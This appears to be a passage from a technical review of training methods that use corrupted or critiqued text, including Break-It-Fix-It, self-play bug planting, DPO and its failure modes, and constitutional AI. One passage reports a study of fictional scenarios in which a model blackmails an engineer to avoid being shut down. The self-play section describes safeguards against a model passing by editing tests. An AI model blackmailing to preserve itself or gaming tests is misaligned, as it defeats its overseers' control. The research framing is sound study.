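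On IteraTeR, copying the input unchanged scored 66.7 on SARI, which compares the words an editor keeps, adds and deletes with those in a reference revision. The best model Diab tested, CoEdIT-large, scored 58.6. Any evaluation of a reviser should therefore include the score for leaving the text unchanged, especially if most of the text it will receive is sound.

### Many good repairs, one target

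The passage about Mara's visit to the office can be repaired in more than one way. A reviser could restore "The guard let her in", write "The guard brought her the keys", or keep the refusal and change the ending to "She was still locked out at nine". All three make sense, but the loss rewards only the original wording. If a reviser divides its probability equally among four good repairs, its loss on that choice is ln 4, or about 1.39, even though every repair it produces would be good.

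Professional editors differ in the same way. In *Towards Automated Document Revision*, Mita, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) had three of them revise the titles, abstracts and introductions of 64 papers on language processing. Each edit was recorded as the old phrase, the new phrase, the type of edit and an optional comment explaining why. Agreement on where to edit averaged only 0.32, but when two or more editors changed the same passage, they agreed on the type of edit 83% of the time. Many of one editor's changes would count as errors if scored against another editor's version.

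With planted errors, the trainer knows that the original text is a good repair, and if the damage was small, it is often the simplest one. Training toward a single repair is a bigger problem for errors that spread through a text, and for real drafts, which have no original to restore. A judge that accepts any good repair would help. For computer code, a parser can partly do this.

### Break-It-Fix-It

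Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, used such a judge to move from planted errors to real ones. They had plenty of broken code written by people, but no corrected versions. A parser, which checks whether code follows the grammar of its language, can distinguish broken code from sound code automatically. In the terms used here, the parser is a detector, their "fixer" is a reviser, and their "breaker" is a corruption that a model learns from data.

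They first trained a fixer, f₀, on sound code that a program had damaged by adding, dropping or replacing tokens. Let Bad be the collection of real broken code and Good the collection of sound code, and let c(x) be 1 if the parser accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. Each round k then has four steps:

1. The fixer tries to repair the real broken code. Repairs that the parser accepts become training pairs:
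   Fₖ = {(x, fₖ₋₁(x)) : x ∈ Bad, c(fₖ₋₁(x)) = 1}
2. The breaker trains on these pairs in reverse, so it learns to turn sound code into realistic broken code:
   bₖ = TRAIN(good → bad) on Fₖ
3. The breaker damages sound code. Outputs that the parser rejects become more training pairs:
   Bₖ = {(bₖ(y), y) : y ∈ Good, c(bₖ(y)) = 0}
4. The fixer trains on both sets:
   fₖ = TRAIN(bad → good) on Fₖ ∪ Bₖ

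A better fixer repairs more of the real code in the next round, which gives the breaker more real errors to learn from.

Yasunaga and Liang tested the method on GitHub-Python, a set of 3 million short pieces of Python code, 38,000 of which contain errors. They held out 15,000 of the broken pieces for testing. The first fixer repaired 62.0% of them, and after two rounds the repair rate rose to 90.5%. On DeepFix, a collection of C programs by students, a compiler checked the repairs, and the repair rate rose from 66.1% to 71.7%. The gain may be smaller partly because the starting model for DeepFix had already trained on errors designed to resemble programmers' common mistakes.

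The comparisons on GitHub-Python show where the improvement came from:

| Training after the first fixer | Repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| More randomly planted errors only | 62.7–63.3% |
| Real broken code, no breaker | 88.6% |
| All four steps | 90.5% |
| All four steps, without the parser's checks | 84.0% |
| Without the parser's checks or the real broken code in step 4 | 80.1% |

Training the first fixer on more randomly corrupted code barely improved it, because the random errors were distributed differently from real ones. In GitHub-Python, programmers left out a parenthesis about ten times as often inside other parentheses as elsewhere, whereas random deletion ignores the surrounding code. Some real errors were also very unlikely to arise at random. Reproducing many indentation errors, for example, requires adding or removing a matching pair of tokens. The first fixer repaired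 39.4% of indentation errors, and the final one repaired 85.9%.

The breaker added less than two points when all the real broken code was available, but it helped more when real errors were scarce. With only a tenth of the broken code, the fixer reached 78.5% without the breaker and 86.7% with it. This suggests that a small set of real errors can teach a model to plant many more like them.

This method depends on the parser, which can check millions of repairs without a reference and accepts different solutions to the same problem. But the parser checks only syntax, so a fixer could delete part of a calculation and still pass. To limit this, Yasunaga and Liang accepted a Python repair only if it differed from the input by fewer than five tokens, though they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the same meaning. They hope that people or a trained model could judge repairs in other tasks.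 For a story, a trained detector would have to replace the parser, and any flaw it missed could enter the training data as a successful repair.

### Planting and repairing bugs in whole repositories

Tests can check more than grammar, because they run the program and compare its behaviour with what it should do. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses tests to train one model to both plant and repair bugs in whole software projects. The model, Code World Model, has 32 billion parameters and can run commands and edit files. The model starts with a project's code and installed software, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

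In its first role, the model works out how to run the tests, plants a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passes the tests, that the bug makes some of them fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. In its second role, the model receives the damaged project and the missing tests, and must make all the tests pass. Before judging a repair, the system restores the original test files so that the model can't succeed by changing them. It also removes the project's version history, where the model could otherwise find the original code.

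A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if any fail. The reward for planting a bug depends on s, the share of attempts that repair it:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward is 0.55 for a bug that the model repairs in a quarter of its attempts and −0.35 for one that it repairs in three quarters. The aim was to produce bugs that are hard but possible to repair. In practice, rewarding every valid bug equally worked nearly as well.

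Self-play training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. The model also did better than it did when trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and ready-made tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the model had not seen such descriptions during self-play. This is strong evidence that practice with planted errors can improve the repair of naturally occurring ones, at least where tests can check the result.

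When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model to plant a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when they told it to remove substantial parts of the code or undo past changes to the project. Training the model only to repair a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs gave worse results than training it to both plant and repair bugs.

Some of the training bugs were the model's own errors. When a repair failed, the system could save the resulting project and give it back to the model as a new problem. Wei and colleagues call these higher-order bugs and compare them to bugs that developers write unintentionally. They stopped after one round because further rounds would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

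A later study, *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit from the same method. Its own version, built for Qwen3-Coder-30B and starting from 101 software problems, raised the SWE-bench Pro score only from 27.7% to 29.1%, little more than the variation between evaluation runs. The study used a different model and a different amount of training data from the original, so it isn't a direct replication.

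Liang and colleagues identified one likely obstacle. Their reinforcement learning method compares several attempts at the same bug and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, none does better than the average, so none is reinforced. In a small diagnostic, this happened with 50 of 63 planted bugs, and all four attempts failed on 47 of them. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B, repaired 17 of those 47 at least once.

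The solution was to have the stronger model demonstrate repairs that the weaker one couldn't find. The weaker model first imitated these repairs, then practised on bugs that it could now repair some of the time. After two rounds, it scored 31.7%, still below the stronger model's 38.5%. Adding the demonstrations without the new way of selecting bugs gave 29.9%. A repair earned a reward only if it made the failing tests pass and kept a chosen set of other tests passing.

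## Preference objectives with corrupted text as the rejected answer

Corrupted text can also train the generator to make fewer errors when it writes from scratch, whereas a reviser can help only once a flawed text exists. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of good examples but has no term for bad ones. The objectives in this section add a term for them, and most make the corrupted text less probable.

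### Penalising single tokens

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for each token x⁻ that the model should not have written:

L = −log(1 − p(x⁻ | earlier tokens))

The penalty is 0.69 for a bad token with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01. It lowers the bad token's probability without specifying which token should become more probable instead, and likely alternatives gain the most. Suppose that after "The guard", the model gives "turned" a probability of 0.5 and "refused" a probability of 0.3. Penalising "turned" then makes "refused" more probable, even though "refused" is no better.

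Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, compare the bad token with a specific alternative. Their method, CRINGE, samples this alternative from the tokens that the model currently ranks highest, leaving out the bad one. If s⁻ and s⁺ are the model's raw scores for the bad token and the alternative, the loss is

L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

If "turned" has a score of 3 and the sampled alternative "let" has a score of 2, the loss is 1.31. If the score of "turned" falls to −1, the loss drops to 0.05, so the bad token only has to rank well below the alternatives. But the alternative comes from the model's own predictions, so it may again be "refused". With both methods, the model also trains on good text in the usual way.

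Adolphs and colleagues apply the loss to every token of a negative sample, which is wasteful when the text is only lightly corrupted. In the Mara passage where the guard turns her away, the first 21 of the 32 words match the original. Training on the original raises the probability of these words, while the penalty on the corrupted copy lowers it. A trainer can use the record of the corruption to penalize only the changed words. This record helps less with a shuffled text, because every sentence is fluent and no single word is wrong.

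After a first round of training on supplied negatives, CRINGE can also train the model on its own errors. The model writes new responses to the training prompts, a classifier trained on the original good and bad examples labels them, and the model trains again on the enlarged set. Adolphs and colleagues found that two rounds could significantly improve performance on tasks such as avoiding unsafe or contradictory replies. Their dialogue models had 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The classifier is a detector in this report's terms, so any shortcut it has learned also affects which of the model's outputs count as errors.

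### Learning order without penalising text

Guan, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Long Text Generation by Modeling Sentence-Level and Discourse-Level Coherence*, trained a generator on shuffled text without making that text less probable. Their model, HINT, is a version of BART that places a marker after each sentence. The network's vector at the marker represents how that sentence relates to the others. From the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of two sentences and a table of trained weights W, HINT calculates the probability that sentence i belongs before sentence j:

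qᵢⱼ = sigmoid(hᵢᵀ W hⱼ)

The order loss is the cross-entropy of these predictions, averaged over all pairs of sentences. A ten-sentence passage has 45 pairs. Each vector depends only on the prompt and the text so far, so it is available to the model while it writes. A second added task is to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning, with scores from another network as the targets. The full loss is

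L = L(next token) + 0.1 · L(order) + 0.1 · L(similarity)

Guan and colleagues calculate each part on different texts:

| Text | Next token | Order | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same text with its sentences shuffled | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same text with a sentence repeated | No | No | Yes |
| Same text with a sentence from elsewhere | No | No | Yes |

Including shuffled text in the next-token loss would teach the model to write shuffled stories, but leaving it out means nothing directly discourages them. The order task can improve the writing only indirectly, by changing the internal vectors that the network also uses to predict words.

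The order task is also easier than it looks. Guan and colleagues used as many negative samples as human-written passages, and shuffled about a third of the negatives. Sentences in an unshuffled passage are always in order, and so are about half the pairs in a shuffled one, so a model that always answered "in order" would be right about seven-eighths of the time. After 100,000 steps of this training on text from books, they fine-tuned HINT on stories with the next-token loss alone. They report that it wrote more coherent stories than BART and other models of the time.

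### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Corrupting an answer creates such a pair without a rater, because the original is treated as preferred and the corrupted version as rejected. In constitutional AI, by contrast, a model chooses between answers according to written principles.

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training, called the reference model. Let c be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since then, and r the change in the rejected answer's. The loss is

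m = β(c − r)

L = −log sigmoid(m)

The margin m grows when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the reference. One training step changes the model in the direction

β · sigmoid(−m) · (∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected))

where ∇ log p is the change to the network's weights that would raise an answer's log-probability fastest. DPO thus raises one answer and lowers the other with equal weight, and that weight shrinks as the margin grows.

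This arrangement suits lightly corrupted text better than a penalty on every token does. The first 21 words of the two Mara passages are identical, so their contributions to c and r cancel exactly. The training signal begins where one passage has "let" and the other has "turned". In a full shuffle, the two texts usually differ from the first sentence onward, so nearly every word contributes to the margin.

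### Why easy negatives stop teaching

At the start of training, DPO gives a fully shuffled story as much weight as a text with a subtle error, even though the model would almost never write the shuffled one. DPO measures change from that starting point, so r = 0 at first for every text, however improbable. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) point out in *Style-Debiased DPO* that every pair starts at a margin of zero, where the sigmoid equals one half.

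The trouble begins when the margin grows.

| Margin | Loss | Weight compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1% |

If most rejected texts share a surface feature, the model can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected texts in nearly every pair by making that feature less probable. For example, shuffling the sentences of the Mara story often puts a pronoun before the name. A model that learns to avoid this can satisfy most of the shuffled pairs without following the story. Those pairs then contribute little to the gradient, so the model learns little from them about the order of events.

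Preference training also starts learning the surface feature at the very first step, as Yamamoto and Kawahara note it does for any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of DPO to describe two ways a feature unrelated to quality influences the model. The feature may be more common in chosen answers, or it may vary together with a feature that does matter. Both are properties of the distribution of pairs, so even an unlimited number of pairs from the same distribution wouldn't remove them.

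### When the chosen answer becomes less likely too

DPO rewards only the difference between c and r, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose that β is 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 2, and the rejected answer's has fallen by 60. The margin is

m = 0.1 × (−2 − (−60)) = 5.8

and the loss is about 0.003, close to its minimum of zero. Yet the chosen answer is now e², or about 7.4, times less likely than before training. The weight on this pair is about 165 times smaller than at the start, so DPO will do almost nothing to correct the drop.

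DPO can fail to promote chosen answers, a problem known as likelihood displacement. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites seven earlier papers on the problem, including one by Razin and colleagues from 2024. It explains the problem by mapping the loss for a prompt where the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. The loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, whatever the chosen answer's probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues also observed this behaviour when they trained a real language model.

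An answer's log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. If the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 while the rejected answer's stayed the same, the loss would drop only from 0.693 to 0.598.

Corrupted pairs may be especially prone to the problem because the two answers share so much text. In the Mara passage, the guard lets her in in one version and turns her away in the other, but both versions end with "She was home with the keys by nine." An update that makes this sentence less probable after he turns her away can easily make it less probable after he lets her in too.

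The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability that the preferred and rejected answers lose in total must go to other answers. Cho and colleagues confirmed that it shifts to answers outside the training data. Those answers may be better or worse than the pair, and the loss function does not distinguish the better ones from the worse ones.

One remedy adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, −α log p(chosen), to DPO. Another, called DPOP, subtracts a penalty of λβ|c| from the margin when c is negative, meaning that the chosen answer has become less probable. Cho and colleagues propose a third, Bounded DPO, which replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture:

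p_mix = λ · p(rejected) + (1 − λ) · p_ref(rejected)

Here p_ref is the probability under the reference model. Even if p(rejected) falls to zero, the mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) · p_ref(rejected), which limits the benefit of lowering the rejected answer's probability further. The table applies each formula to the worked example. A positive change means the objective discourages the outcome.

| Objective | Change in loss |
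|---|---|
| DPO | −0.690 |
| DPO with fine-tuning loss, α = 0.1 | −0.490 |
| DPO with fine-tuning loss, α = 1 | +1.310 |
| DPOP, λ = 10 | −0.671 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | +0.067 |

The fine-tuning loss works only if α is large enough. Cho and colleagues found the same when they mapped the loss for four values of α. At 0.01 and 0.1 it still behaved like DPO, at 1 it behaved as intended, and at 10 it pulled the model far from the reference. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the fine-tuning term influences the chosen answer at least ten times as much as DPO does. The model then learns mostly by imitating the originals, and the corrupted texts contribute little.

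DPOP barely changes the result in this example. A larger λ would strengthen the penalty, but the model could offset it by lowering the rejected answer further. Bounded DPO prevents this. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, or at least half when λ = 0.5.

Bounded DPO also reportedly outperforms the alternatives in experiments. However, its bound is a drawback for easy negatives. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, lowering the rejected answer's probability can add no more than 0.07 to the margin. After that, the model can reduce the loss only by raising the chosen answer's probability, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

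### Corrupted reasoning in SaFeR-ToolKit

*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) used corrupted answers in DPO to train models to respond safely to questions about images. Before answering, the model writes a trace of named steps, such as checking what the image contains, judging what the user intends, and deciding whether to refuse. Xu, He and colleagues call these steps virtual tools, although each one is only text. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the good traces and answers.

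To make rejected answers, Gemini first corrupted 3,000 of the good examples. It applied one of five types of error to each, chosen at random:

- leaving out a necessary step
- choosing a step that doesn't suit the task
- writing content that doesn't match the name of the step
- inventing facts or misdescribing the image
- breaking the logical connection between steps

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on these 3,000 flawed examples. It learned to write flawed traces from an image and a question, and supplied the rejected answers for all 18,654 preference pairs. This is cheaper than having Gemini corrupt every example, and Xu and colleagues expect its traces to be harder for the trained model to reject because they resemble that model's own output. But the small model doesn't edit a good trace, so there is no record of a specific change, and some of its traces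 may contain no serious flaw.

Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL went through up to three training stages: fine-tuning on 6,000 good examples, DPO on the pairs, and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini gave the top score, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | 3B, safety | 3B, helpfulness | 7B, safety | 7B, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
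| None | 29.4 | 45.0 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.9 | 50.4 | 73.2 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 70.8 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 81.7 | 65.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 |
| All three | 84.4 | 71.1 | 86.3 | 80.8 |

DPO improved both models, and it still helped when reinforcement learning followed. But reinforcement learning improved safety about three times as much as DPO when each was applied directly after fine-tuning. This is consistent with the idea that training on a model's own errors helps, although the reinforcement learning reward also directly measured safety and helpfulness.

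The gain from DPO can't all be credited to the corruption, because the DPO stage also added thousands of good traces. Fine-tuning on those traces alone would have shown how much the rejected ones contributed. The trained model could also have learned to tell two models' outputs apart, since Gemini wrote the chosen answers and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones.

### When a weaker model writes the rejected answer

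The delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, holds that a preference pair needs only a reliable difference in quality between its two answers. A larger model writes the chosen answer and a smaller one from the same family writes the rejected one. No judge compares the answers, and neither is deliberately corrupted. The chosen answers don't have to be better than what the trained model could already write.

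Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why two fixed generators are a problem. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If the larger model uses it in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, a classifier that looks only at this feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

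½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the classifier is right 75% of the time. Adding more pairs does not change the accuracy because the same two models write all of them. Even when the overall shares are equal, the feature can still predict the label within each subject, for example if the larger model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in coding.

The formula helps compare generated negatives with rule-made ones. Shuffling leaves a text's length, vocabulary and formatting almost unchanged, so a classifier can't use these features to tell the original from the shuffled copy. But no pronoun comes before the name in the original Mara passage, while one does in 81% of its shuffled copies. A classifier using only that feature would pick the original from a pair about 90% of the time.

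Curci and colleagues rebuilt an existing preference dataset using several pairs of models. The original dataset drew on many models and used a language model as the judge. The table shows how chosen and rejected answers differed in length.

| Source of chosen and rejected answers | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | 510 |
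| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 48% | 0 |

For the pairs of OLMo models, length did little to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, but formatting did more. On school word problems, a simple classifier given only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo pair and every time for another pair of models.

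When Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo model on the original dataset, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 percentage points. Training on answers from single pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Wrong labels could explain some of the difference, because they had also removed the judge and a larger model doesn't always write the better answer. But a shortcut explains the results better than wrong labels do, since wrong labels should make the pairs harder to learn. Models learned to rank the single-pair answers correctly about 27% more often than those in the original dataset, without a matching gain on the benchmarks.

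They then drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, and used benchmark scores to decide which model's answer to prefer. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B. It rose only slightly for a third model and not at all for Mistral 7B. All results remained well below those with the original dataset. Using several generators weakens the shortcut, but some features vary with ability across the whole pool. For example, if stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

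If a model rewrites the whole text while planting an error, its style becomes another difference between the chosen and rejected answers. To avoid this, the same model can write both answers, or the model planting the error can change as little of the original as possible.

### Removing the shortcut

Adding ties to the training data discourages the shortcut. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in a surface feature, with one labeled chosen at random, so the shortcut doesn't help predict the label. If each answer is labeled chosen half the time, the average loss on a tie is lowest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.69, compared with 2.51 at a margin of 5. Training therefore pushes the model to stop preferring either answer.

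If a shuffled text still makes sense, labelling it as the rejected answer is a mistake. Someone who recognises that both orders are sound could relabel the pair as a tie, which would teach the model not to reject every change of order.

Moya and colleagues studied which ties are worth adding. A tie changes nothing if the model's margin on it is already zero, so their simplest method chooses the ties with the largest margins in either direction. This requires running the model but no further training. They report that the selected ties reduced reliance on surface features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones. Their proofs cover only small changes to a simplified model, so the evidence for real language models is experimental.

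Yamamoto and Kawahara used DPO to try to improve a model's recall of facts from documents on which it had recently trained. For each question, they used a prepared answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two-thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the prepared ones only in style, so these pairs were naturally tied on correctness. DPO made these correct answers less likely too, and accuracy didn't improve.

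Their solution has a language model check each rejected answer. If the answer is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is right, the method reverses the preference, making the model's own answer the chosen one. Reversed pairs get a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of wrong answers, to balance the two groups. With one wrong answer for every two right ones, each reversed pair has half the normal weight. The two reversed pairs then cancel the normal pair's effect on the model's style, leaving the difference in facts.

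With this change, the model reached an overall accuracy of 0.982 on AToKE, a test of whether a model can give both the old and new versions of facts that change over time. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. Reversing pairs also lowered the probability of the token that ends each prepared answer, and the model began to repeat itself endlessly until Yamamoto and Kawahara left that token out of the loss.

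In these results, planted errors worked better as rejected answers than unfiltered answers from the model. Because the planted change is known, a correct answer is less likely to be used as the rejected one. This holds only if the corruption makes the text worse.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for shortcuts while the model trains. They worked with reward models, whose loss has the same form as DPO's, with the difference between the two answers' scores as the margin. Their method reverses the logic of a corruption, since it changes the surface of a chosen answer while keeping its meaning. Rules alter features such as formatting, wordiness or tone, and the reward model scores the new version. If the margin changes a lot, the model probably relied on the surface, so the original pair gets less weight:

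weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Sensitivity is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty for altered versions that score below the rejected answer. If the margin falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and no penalty applies, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. The method uses the altered answers only to measure sensitivity and doesn't train on them.

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard questions pair good answers with misleadingly attractive bad ones.

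| Reward model | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, sensitivity measured once before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 54.4% | 74.2% |

Choosing at random between two answers would score 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled by surface features to doing no better than chance on the hard questions. It got better at resisting the shortcut, but this doesn't show that it learned to recognise quality in these cases.

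Measuring sensitivity before training made the model worse than leaving the weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues explain that the model hasn't yet formed the preferences that later make a pair harmful. Filtering corrupted samples for difficulty only once may have the same problem, since a pair that was hard at first can become easy once the model finds a shortcut. Liu and colleagues haven't tested the method with DPO, and it examines only the chosen answers, while the telltale feature in corrupted pairs is usually in the rejected answer.

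## How this compares with constitutional AI and other critique methods

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to train an assistant to avoid harm without having people label harmful answers. The model writes an answer that may be bad, and a model then judges it against a written principle. Unlike training with synthetically corrupted samples, this method has no record of a planted change to show what is wrong with the answer.

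### Constitutional AI step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started from a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a model wrote another 140,335.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer accordingly, for instance by identifying anything unethical or illegal in it.
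3. The model rewrites the answer in light of its critique.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has written four revisions, with a newly drawn principle each time.
5. Bai and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and all the revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised response advises the user against it.

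Constitutional AI fine-tunes the new model on the revised answers, leaving out the harmful first answers and the critiques. The model therefore learns to give the revised answer at the first attempt, but gets no practice in criticising or revising. Constitutional AI uses critiques to improve a generator's training examples, whereas CriticGPT's training was meant to produce a better critic.

In the second stage, a model's preferences replace human ones:

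1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A feedback model reads both answers, labeled A and B, and a randomly drawn principle, such as one asking which answer is less harmful.
3. The probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to one, become the label for the pair.
4. A preference model (another name for a reward model) trains on these labels and on 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness.
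5. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

The labels in step 3 show how strongly the feedback model prefers A or B. If its log-probabilities are −0.5 for A and −1.5 for B, the label is 73% for A. A preference model that converts score differences into probabilities with a sigmoid fits this label best when A scores 1 point higher. A planted error normally gives a label of 100%, which a sigmoid never reaches, so a larger score difference always fits better.

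Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. With this limit, the best-fitting difference between two responses' scores can't exceed ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Without it, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

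Crowdworkers judged the final constitutional AI assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favours constitutional AI, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion.

Training for too long also taught the assistant shortcuts. It became too harsh or added stock phrases to most of its answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

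### How Anthropic uses its constitution in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, whereas the previous one was a list of separate principles. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including answers that fit the constitution and rankings of possible answers. These answers and rankings resemble the revisions and preference labels of the 2022 method, although Anthropic says its approach has changed significantly since then.

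An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 shows how much a revision step can contribute. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce harmful behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about a difficult ethical problem. Claude wrote the user's request and a first answer, then reviewed the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution provided and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

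Without this last step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the test scenarios, compared with 22% before any of this training. Kutasov and colleagues credit the rewriting with a 19-fold reduction, which implies a rate of about 1% with the step included. This is strong evidence that revising examples against a written standard can make them more useful. The comparison doesn't show whether a written critique helped, because omitting the step removed both the review and the rewriting.

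In the same study, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios much like those in the test, keeping only examples in which the assistant behaved well. When another language model selected the examples, training lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. Selecting them by the preference model's scores worked even less well. The researchers believe that the preference model of the time was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these scenarios.

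Anthropic's training now goes beyond critique and revision. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work by Anthropic, lists documents about the constitution, chat examples that follow it, and varied reinforcement learning environments. Each lowered the misbehaviour rate on scenarios held out from training.

### Who decides that a text is flawed

People can write both the critique and the repair. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, called this Critique and Revise (CnR). They collected 1,000 prompts, each paired with an answer. The answers varied in quality; people had written about a quarter of them, and three fairly weak models had written the rest. For each answer, an annotator gave a score, listed strengths and weaknesses, and wrote an improved version that had to address every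 listed weakness and change nothing else. A second annotator reviewed every record.

Even these critiques could miss the main problem. In one example, the question is why hydrogen peroxide comes in coloured bottles. The initial answer is that light and heat break the chemical down, with no mention of the bottles. The critique is that the answer should include more about the importance of proper storage. The revision adds that dark bottles block the light, which fixes a flaw the critique didn't identify.

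Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct on the 1,000 records. The fine-tuned model then revised ChatGPT's answers to 80 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared each revision with the original. The revisions had a win rate of 56.6% after one round and 65.9% after five. These models are from 2023, but the result shows that a small set of careful human critiques can have a measurable effect. One drawback was that the model was trained to write the first answers, including the weak ones, as well as the critiques and revisions. Masking the loss on the first answers would have avoided this.

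Prompted self-refinement needs no training. The same model answers, criticises its answer, and revises it, using a different prompt for each step. The best-known version is Self-Refine (2023).

A critic can also learn from the revisions its critiques lead to. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this kind called refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO). The critic writes four critiques of each answer, and the model that wrote the answer revises it five times in response to each critique. A judge model then compares each revision with the original answer twice, swapping their order the second time. The critique's utility U is the revisions' win rate across these ten comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win, so seven wins, two ties and one loss give 0.8.

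Training aims for a critic that assigns each critique c the probability

p*(c) = p(c) · exp(U/β) / Z

Here p(c) is the critique's probability before training, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. The constant β controls how strongly utility counts. If β is 0.5, a critique with a utility of 0.8 gains a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2, on one with a utility of 0.4. For each sampled critique, the loss is half the squared difference between the two sides of this equation after taking logarithms:

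L = ½ (log [p_new(c) / p(c)] + log Z − U/β)²

Yu and colleagues trained several critics this way and tested them with GPT-4 as the judge. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the critic, the share of revisions preferred to the original rose from 70.8% to 81.1%. The same critic reached only 72.3% when it was trained on a judge's preferences between critiques, without considering the revisions. RCO also improved accuracy on questions with known answers, so the gains did not come only from revisions that looked better to a judge.

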